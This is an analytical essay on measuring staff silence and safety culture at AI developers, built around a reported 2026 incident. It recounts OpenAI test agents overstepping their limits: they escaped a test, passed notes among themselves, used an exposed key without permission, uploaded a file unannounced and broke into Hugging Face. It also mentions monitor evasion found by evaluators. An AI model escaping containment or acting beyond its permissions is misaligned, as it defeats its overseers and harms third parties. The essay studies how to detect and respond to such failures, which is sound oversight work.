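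There is some reason to suspect normalisation of deviance, meaning that the behaviour no longer looked strange. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists other misbehaviour that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, about a day before the team's observation. In one case a model had used somebody's exposed access key without permission, and in another a model had uploaded a file to the public internet without telling the user. However, the public record doesn't show whether the same people saw these cases, or what they thought of them.

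On 27 June the on-call staff investigated the alert rather than keeping quiet about it, correctly worked out what the agents were doing, and judged that the test could go on. They may have thought that looking for weaknesses was roughly what agents were supposed to do in a hacking test. They may also have expected the test's owner to refuse to stop it, which would be deference. Nothing published so far supports or rules out deference.

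The responders on 5 and 6 July did better. They took the software store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's maker. But they treated the problem as a security fault and did not expect the agents to look for another way out. At the DealBook Summit in November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that models had only now become capable enough for the company to have to think about safety and security in this way, and called it a big cultural change, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). This supports the idea that staff were relying on habits formed with weaker models. But Brockman has an interest in presenting the danger as new because OpenAI is being sued, and the employees who sent the emails had foreseen part of it.

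The record contains one fairly clear unheeded warning, several failures of understanding and no proven case of deference. More evidence could change this. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and it does not appear to have published that review by early December.

### What a survey in spring would have shown

If OpenAI had surveyed its staff at the end of April 2026 about the previous three months, the survey would have missed the message board, because the agents posted their first note on 12 May. It could have covered the warnings about monitoring if the employees had sent them by the end of April.

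A psychological safety survey would probably have reassured the board, since both Korbak and colleagues and OpenAI's research leaders describe open debate before the October dismissals. Staff who speak freely can score highly on Edmondson's scale even when speaking up changes nothing.

The most useful question would have been whether people got a decision or a reasoned answer when they last raised a safety concern. Even then, the signal would have been faint. With a response rate of 30%, the chance that at least one of the two employees who wrote to executives would have answered the survey is

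1 − 0.7² = 51%

if they were as likely to reply as anyone else. If ten people had sent similar warnings, about three of them would have replied. Three complaints among several hundred questionnaires are easy to overlook, and a host that withholds results for groups smaller than eight might not have shown which team they came from.

A percentage would also have left out what the warnings were about, which matters most. A board would have learned less from "20% of concerns went unanswered" than from one sentence saying that nobody was monitoring the newest models during testing. The survey would have needed a space for people to describe their concerns, with the host removing identifying details.

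A question about pressure to meet deadlines might have worked better, because many more people would have had something to report. The executives' reply suggests that the release schedule mattered a lot. If as many staff had reported undue pressure as at Boeing in 2016, that would have been a good reason to look more closely at testing, though it would not have predicted that the incident would involve Hugging Face or happen in July.

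### What an observer would have seen

An observer who sat in on scheduled meetings would probably have missed the decisive moments, which fell on Saturday 27 June and on Sunday 5 July, during the Independence Day weekend. The advice not to stop the test may have taken one or two people a few minutes, perhaps in a chat channel rather than a meeting.

An observer on the calls of 5 and 6 July would mostly have seen people working quickly and well. Under the protocol for incident calls, the observer records who proposes stopping the system. Somebody evidently did propose it, because the responders took the software store offline. The observer also records whether the group tests its first explanation. The responders had found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If nobody asked whether anyone had seen these agents do anything similar before, the observer could have recorded the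 omission or asked the question. Asking could have led the responders to the on-call staff from 27 June.

This depends on the observer knowing enough about AI agents to think of asking the question. A psychologist trained to spot a chair who dominates meetings might have reported, correctly, that the team cooperated well. Lloyd's Register's inspectors reached a similarly favourable conclusion on Deepwater Horizon.

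An interviewer would have had a better chance than an observer of getting a warning. There were 46 days in which an interviewer could have asked the team from late May, "What is the strangest thing you have seen a model do this month, and whom did you tell?" The team could have answered even if they had not thought the behaviour dangerous. But the question would have worked only if the interviewer had happened to pick someone from that team and had known what to do with the answer.

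### What escalation times would have shown

Of these measures, escalation time fits this incident best. If the team had logged what it saw on 26 May, and the company counted a case as late after five working days, this one would have been late from 3 June, 38 days before the intrusion. By 5 July it would have been open for 40 days.

The median escalation delay would have hidden the incident. Suppose staff logged 101 odd results that quarter and took a median of two days to escalate them. If one of those cases had stayed open for 40 days instead of two, the median would still have been two days. A board would also have needed a list of the oldest open cases.

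All this assumes that the team recorded the behaviour. If they only talked about it, no clock would have started. Auditors could have searched for unrecorded cases in a random sample of logs, but they would have needed a large sample. If one run in 1,000 contained notes between agents, a sample of 100 runs would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999^100).

Response-time data would have misleadingly counted the June alert as a success, because staff responded to it and reached a conclusion. To find the mistake, a second person would have had to recheck the decision. If the company had closed 200 alerts in June and rechecked a random 50, it would have had a 25% chance of including this one. Rechecking every alert in which an agent had crossed a boundary would have been certain to include it. The recheck also had to happen within 14 days, so a quarterly audit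 would have come too late.

A register of safety concerns and replies might have let an outsider see that executives answered a question about monitoring by talking about the release schedule. But the employees wrote by email, and an assessor who respects private messages would not have read those emails. OpenAI would have needed a register that staff trusted enough to use.

An assessor could have asked for a list of all tests of the newest models and which of them ran without monitoring. This check has little to do with culture, but it might have worked better than any of these measures, because the list would have shown the gap that the employees complained about whether or not anyone felt free to mention it.

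### How much of this is hindsight?

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on the case. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its post from the same day says they "should have".

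The June alert is easy to pick out now because we know what followed. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company calls the Hugging Face break-in the most severe of its kind, so most of the others ended less badly. To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many alerts looked just as serious at the time and came to nothing.

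OpenAI could test this by giving outside security staff the evidence that was available on 27 June, mixed with 19 other alerts from the same months, and asking which tests they would have stopped. The reviewers should not know how any of the cases ended, so they would have to be people who had not followed the news closely, or the company would have to disguise the details. If most of them stopped the June test and let most of the others run, the on-call staff made a poor decision. If most of them also let the June test run, the staff's judgement was ordinary and the company needed a stricter rule. If they stopped all 20, the exercise would mainly show that outsiders are cautious when they don't have to meet the deadline themselves.

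Culture at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation either. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers, as the New York Times noted. OpenAI's spokesman made the same point when commenting on the lawsuit, as reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The other companies may have had similar weaknesses in their cultures, or the models may have improved faster than anyone's precautions. A survey at OpenAI alone could not have distinguished between these explanations.

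Even an earlier warning might not have prevented the break-in. The rebuilt software store came online early on 6 July, and agents found another way to the internet less than two days later. If the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, fixed the same weakness and restarted the test, they might only have delayed the break-in. To prevent it, someone would also have had to see that the agents themselves were the problem, and keep them shut down or watch them much more closely.

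### What OpenAI changed

Since August, OpenAI has put more of these decisions into rules. Its plan sets out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 27 June the on-call staff seem to have needed a reason to stop the test, but under the new 30-minute rule they would have needed a reason to continue it. They could not have called the alert false, because they had confirmed what the agents were doing. The rule also lets a responder stop a test without confronting the person who owns it. However, it applies only to the most severe alerts, and it is unclear whether the June alert would have counted as one.

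OpenAI has also published some response times. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a weak test, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors. A real escape in September is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, whereas the observation in May took at least 40 days to reach the leaders responsible. But a later search found other cases of unauthorised internet access that OpenAI had missed, which an average response time does not include.

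These figures measure how fast a machine's alert reaches a person, not whether an employee who notices something odd reports it. In September, OpenAI introduced a process that lets any employee flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, first described by Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that the company promises to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no fixed limit.

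If the process records when each employee raised a concern and what reply they got, it would supply most of the data that was missing in May. It might still miss a warning like the one in the emails, which was about poor monitoring in general rather than a particular incident.

In late September, OpenAI said it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised, which is one sign that warnings now carry more weight. But lawmakers, journalists and the attorney general were watching the company at the time, so the decision is weak evidence of what executives would do under less scrutiny. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says that models must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development and deployment. An assessor could check how often those reviews delay a model, and whether delays become rarer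 as more time passes after the incident.

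## Who should do the measuring, and what should a bad result trigger?

A company has the best access to its own staff and records, but also the strongest interest in a good result. OpenAI, for example, could count how often its new safety reviews delay a model, but outsiders would have to trust the count. Who has to respond to a bad result matters just as much as who does the measuring. At Texas City, on Deepwater Horizon and at Boeing, somebody had measured a problem before the accident, but the danger remained.

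### Four possible measurers

| Measurer | Access | Independence | Trust of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Low | Low for questions about bosses |
| A contractor it pays | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who hires it and who can end the contract | Fair, if managers never see the answers |
| An embedded assessor | At best close to an employee's | Fair, but the company chooses whom to admit | Potentially high, unless staff fear being seen with one |
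| A regulator | Whatever the law allows | High | Mixed, because a bad answer may bring a fine |

A contractor can criticise the company that pays it, as Telos did in its very blunt report for BP's refinery. But a company chooses when to commission a review, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers may be more willing to do so when they expect favourable findings. A fixed schedule removes that choice. The contractor should also answer to the board, and managers should not be able to end its contract.

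The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, sets minimum terms for assessors inside AI companies. Under these terms, AI companies should not own or govern an assessor, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that assessors should hold no shares in the company.

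These terms deal with money, but not with assessors' friendships at the company or their hopes of working there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed. Both measures have drawbacks, since few people have the skills to do this work and a new assessor needs time to learn the company's systems.

An embedded assessor is the best placed of the four to study staff silence. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to interview staff, send them questionnaires, attend meetings and read internal messages. They note as a drawback for the developer that staff may reveal concerns they have not raised with management, but those concerns are the most valuable evidence for anyone measuring silence.

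A regulator can compel answers and compare companies, but it may know less about the technology, and staff who fear a fine or a scandal may protect their employer. It therefore makes sense to divide the work. An outside organization that reports to the board could run the survey, while embedded assessors interview staff, observe their work and check records. The regulator could set a few core questions and receive the results. The company would supply its records and act on the findings.

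### What the law asks for today

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to asking for a culture survey. Measure 8.3 of its safety chapter commits companies that sign to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and gives seven examples of indicators. Three of them bear directly on silence and deference:

- **Surveys:** anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework.
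- **Challenge:** the company allows clear communication about decisions on systemic risk, and allows people to challenge them.
- **Reporting channels:** staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.

The other four concern the tone that leaders set, the incentives and independence of risk staff, a yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists internal challenge and reminders about whistleblower protection among the chapter's expectations.

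These are examples joined by "and/or", so a company can sign the Code and never survey anyone. The survey example asks whether staff feel comfortable, which gives a general impression rather than an account of what they did. It also describes only a good result, with no instructions for a bad one. The Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they meet the EU AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce against them from 2 August 2026.

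California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, creates firmer duties for a narrower group. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent or punish their reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause for their belief. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

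Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

An engineer who keeps training runs on schedule may not be a covered employee, though an older California law protects anyone who reports a suspected legal violation. The threshold is also high, and a tester who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May 2026 would have found it hard to say that more than 50 lives were at stake.

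Since 2 August 2026, an existing EU directive on whistleblowers has protected people who report breaches of the EU AI Act from retaliation. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The feedback must state what action the company has taken or plans to take, and why, which is close to a legal right to a reasoned answer. However, this right covers breaches of the Act, and a dangerous practice may not break any rule. It is also unclear how far the directive protects a researcher employed in San Francisco.

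The deadlines are long for this kind of work. If somebody at OpenAI had filed a report on 26 May under these rules, the company could have waited until about 2 September to give feedback, about seven weeks after the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

None of these rules requires a company to measure how often staff keep quiet or defer, use an outside host for the survey, reach a minimum response rate, publish the results or respond in any particular way to bad results. They also let the company choose who runs its reporting channel. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

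Outside audits can't yet be relied on to measure safety culture. Charnock and colleagues describe an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document promising to let an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. That promise is voluntary, and an assessment of "safety practices" may or may not include a culture survey.

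### What the assessors of autumn 2026 may examine

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company laptops and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

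OpenAI announced its four assessors in November. The table compares the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Is culture in scope? | Who can redact or withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Not by name, but "practices" could cover it | Anthropic, in narrow categories. It has no veto, and METR can dispute a redaction in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | No | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
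| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, with a study of monitoring to follow | No | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of tests for behaviour such as deception | No | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | No | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some lessons |

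thezvi notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They are also short. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

The rules on talking to staff would seriously hinder measuring employees' silence. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A tester who fears a manager therefore couldn't describe that fear to Apollo without the company first knowing about the conversation. None of the four assessors can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Mother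 Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its limits on assessors make some sense for a study of how models behave, which can rely largely on test results and logs, but they would make a study of staff behaviour nearly worthless because the company would be choosing which employees the assessors interview.

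METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. At Anthropic, it could begin by asking whether staff properly escalate and review the alerts that monitors raise, which is a question about both technology and culture that Charnock and colleagues want assessors to check. In its first embedded study, in March 2026, METR found ways to evade Anthropic's monitors, but Charnock and colleagues note that the published account did not mention testing how staff responded to alerts.

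### Two surveys that managers can't cancel

After the 737 Max crashes, the US Congress required the FAA to survey its safety culture every year, so managers can't drop the survey after an embarrassing result. If the questions stay the same, readers can also follow the trend. A law could require the same of AI developers, though it could not make employees answer.

Such a law should require more than a questionnaire, because questionnaires can miss beliefs that staff take for granted, as the National Academies warned. Congress aimed the FAA survey at the regulator's own staff, although Boeing's employees designed and built the aircraft. An AI law would have to cover the developers first.

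Australia offers a model for surveying many companies at once. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, piloted a risk culture survey with general insurers in 2021 and later extended it to other financial firms. Employees of different firms answer the same questions. APRA shows each firm how its results compare with its peers' and publishes general patterns without naming firms. APRA's rules also require each board to form a view of the firm's risk culture, identify any changes it wants and make sure the firm takes steps towards them.

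The board's duty to form a view is the part most worth copying, because it means the board can't simply file the results. Comparing firms would work less well with only a handful of frontier developers. An AI regulator could use the same questions to decide where to look more closely, but should not publish a ranking.

### One year in a company of 3,000

No company has tried the programme proposed here. It assumes that 600 of the 3,000 employees train, test, monitor or approve models. Every quarter, the host surveys all 600 and a different 600 of the other 2,400, so that everyone takes part at least once a year. The survey consists of the ten questions about recent events and a space for describing a concern.

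| Quarter | Besides the survey |
|---|---|
| 1 | Assessors list every training run and test, and note which ones have no monitoring. They interview 30 people about three recent decisions |
| 2 | Auditors follow a random sample of odd test results forward to see who heard about them. Assessors interview 30 people, mostly from teams with poor scores or few replies |
| 3 | Assessors observe evaluation sign-offs and run a surprise exercise in which a junior employee holds the key fact and some of the instructions from above are wrong. They interview 30 of the people involved |
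| 4 | A second outside team recodes a sample of the interviews and compares current safety limits with the original ones. Assessors interview 30 people about concerns raised earlier in the year |

Throughout the year, a second person rechecks every alert in which an AI agent crossed a boundary, and the assessors keep a list of the oldest unanswered concerns.

The host alone sees individual answers, which it receives without names. The people who read the results need different amounts of detail:

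| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Their own interview notes, company records, and results for groups with at least eight replies |
| The board's safety committee | Results by team and rank, every urgent finding and every overdue answer |
| All staff, including managers | The company-wide summary, at the same time as one another |
| The regulator | The summary and the list of urgent findings, with names removed |
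| The public | Once a year, the method, the response rate, the number of urgent findings and how many got an answer on time |

Managers may also see their own team's result if at least eight people replied, but not the written comments, which could reveal who wrote them.

### Which findings can't wait for the quarterly report

Survey percentages vary too much by chance to serve as an alarm. Suppose 360 of the 600 key staff reply, and a quarter of them, 90 people, disagreed with a senior colleague about safety. If 40% of those 90 said nothing, the standard error is about 5 points. That share would have to move by about 14 points from one quarterly survey to the next before chance became an unlikely explanation. A single credible report that someone changed a test result can serve as an alarm without this calculation.

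The urgent findings should therefore be facts that someone can check.

| Finding | Who must hear of it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| A specific danger in current work | Someone who can stop the work, the same day, and the board committee within two working days | The work pauses unless that person records why it is safe to continue |
| Someone altered a test result, punished a colleague for raising a concern or interfered with the survey | The board committee, within two working days | An investigation by someone from outside, in which the accused have no say |
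| A safety concern has had no reasoned answer for ten working days | The board committee, within two more working days | The chief executive answers in writing within five working days |
| Managers have renewed the same safety exception twice | The board committee, within five working days | The policy's owner ends the exception or explains in writing why the rule should change |
| A team has a poor score or a sharp fall in replies | The board committee, in the quarterly report | Assessors visit the team and recheck its next important test |

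A poor score should not stop a release or cost a manager a bonus, because most teams with one would have no serious incident.

A reply to a concern should count as an answer only if it gives the decision, the evidence for it, the person responsible and a date by which an assessor can check the result. A reply that cites only the release schedule would not count. The reply must also come from someone with the power to grant what was requested, which the managers at the Texas City refinery lacked.

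In the summer of 2026, these deadlines would have left some time to act before the intrusion. If the team that saw the agents' message board had reported it on 26 May and received no reply, the board committee would have known by 11 June, 30 days before the intrusion. The chief executive's answer would have been due by 18 June. That answer could still have been wrong, and none of the deadlines would have applied if the team had told nobody.

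Such deadlines are demanding but realistic for a specific fault. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it. They recommend making a named senior employee accountable for the response, and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, the most serious cases could go to a government body. They also want developers to publish which recommendations they accept and why they decline the rest.

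The host should run an anonymous mailbox through which the person who raised a concern can say whether the reply addresses it. If they say it doesn't, an assessor reads both sides and decides whether the case stays open. Without this check, a manager could close any case with a polite reply that doesn't address the concern.

### Ritual, gaming, secrecy and cost

A company could carry out all of this, report the results to its board every quarter and still change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. The best protection is to record what each finding changed. After a year, the board should ask for a list of tests repeated, runs paused, rules rewritten and concerns rejected for a good reason. If the list is empty although staff reported real problems,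 the programme has failed. The company can drop any question that has neither prompted a check nor improved a prediction.

If each company's score is made public, managers will coach their staff, and loyal employees will give flattering answers. But if the results stay secret, the public can't tell whether a company ignored a warning. Publishing how each company handled warnings, instead of its score, eases this conflict. For example, a company could report that assessors raised 12 urgent findings and that it answered nine on time, with three overdue. This would encourage companies to answer faster, which is what the public should want.

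Managers could still try to keep the number of urgent findings down, so the host and the assessors, not the company, should decide which findings are urgent. The regulator should be able to inspect the full list. Redactions need a similar check. METR has the right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. This is a good model for culture findings, because their embarrassing parts will rarely be trade secrets.

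Companies learn where to spend money on safeguards partly from people who are willing to say what is missing, as two OpenAI employees did before the July incident. That is a reason to survey safety culture, although some engineers would rather spend the money on better monitors and stronger isolation for AI agents. They have a point, and a company that does not yet monitor its most capable models should start doing so before it pays for a survey.

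The programme would also take little work for a company of this size. If everyone replied and took ten minutes, the survey would use 800 hours of staff time a year, and 120 one-hour interviews would add another 120. Six full-time outsiders would work about 10,200 hours. The total, about 11,100 hours, is equal to 0.2% of the roughly 5.1 million hours that 3,000 employees work in a year. Answering the concerns would take longer, but the company ought to be doing that already.
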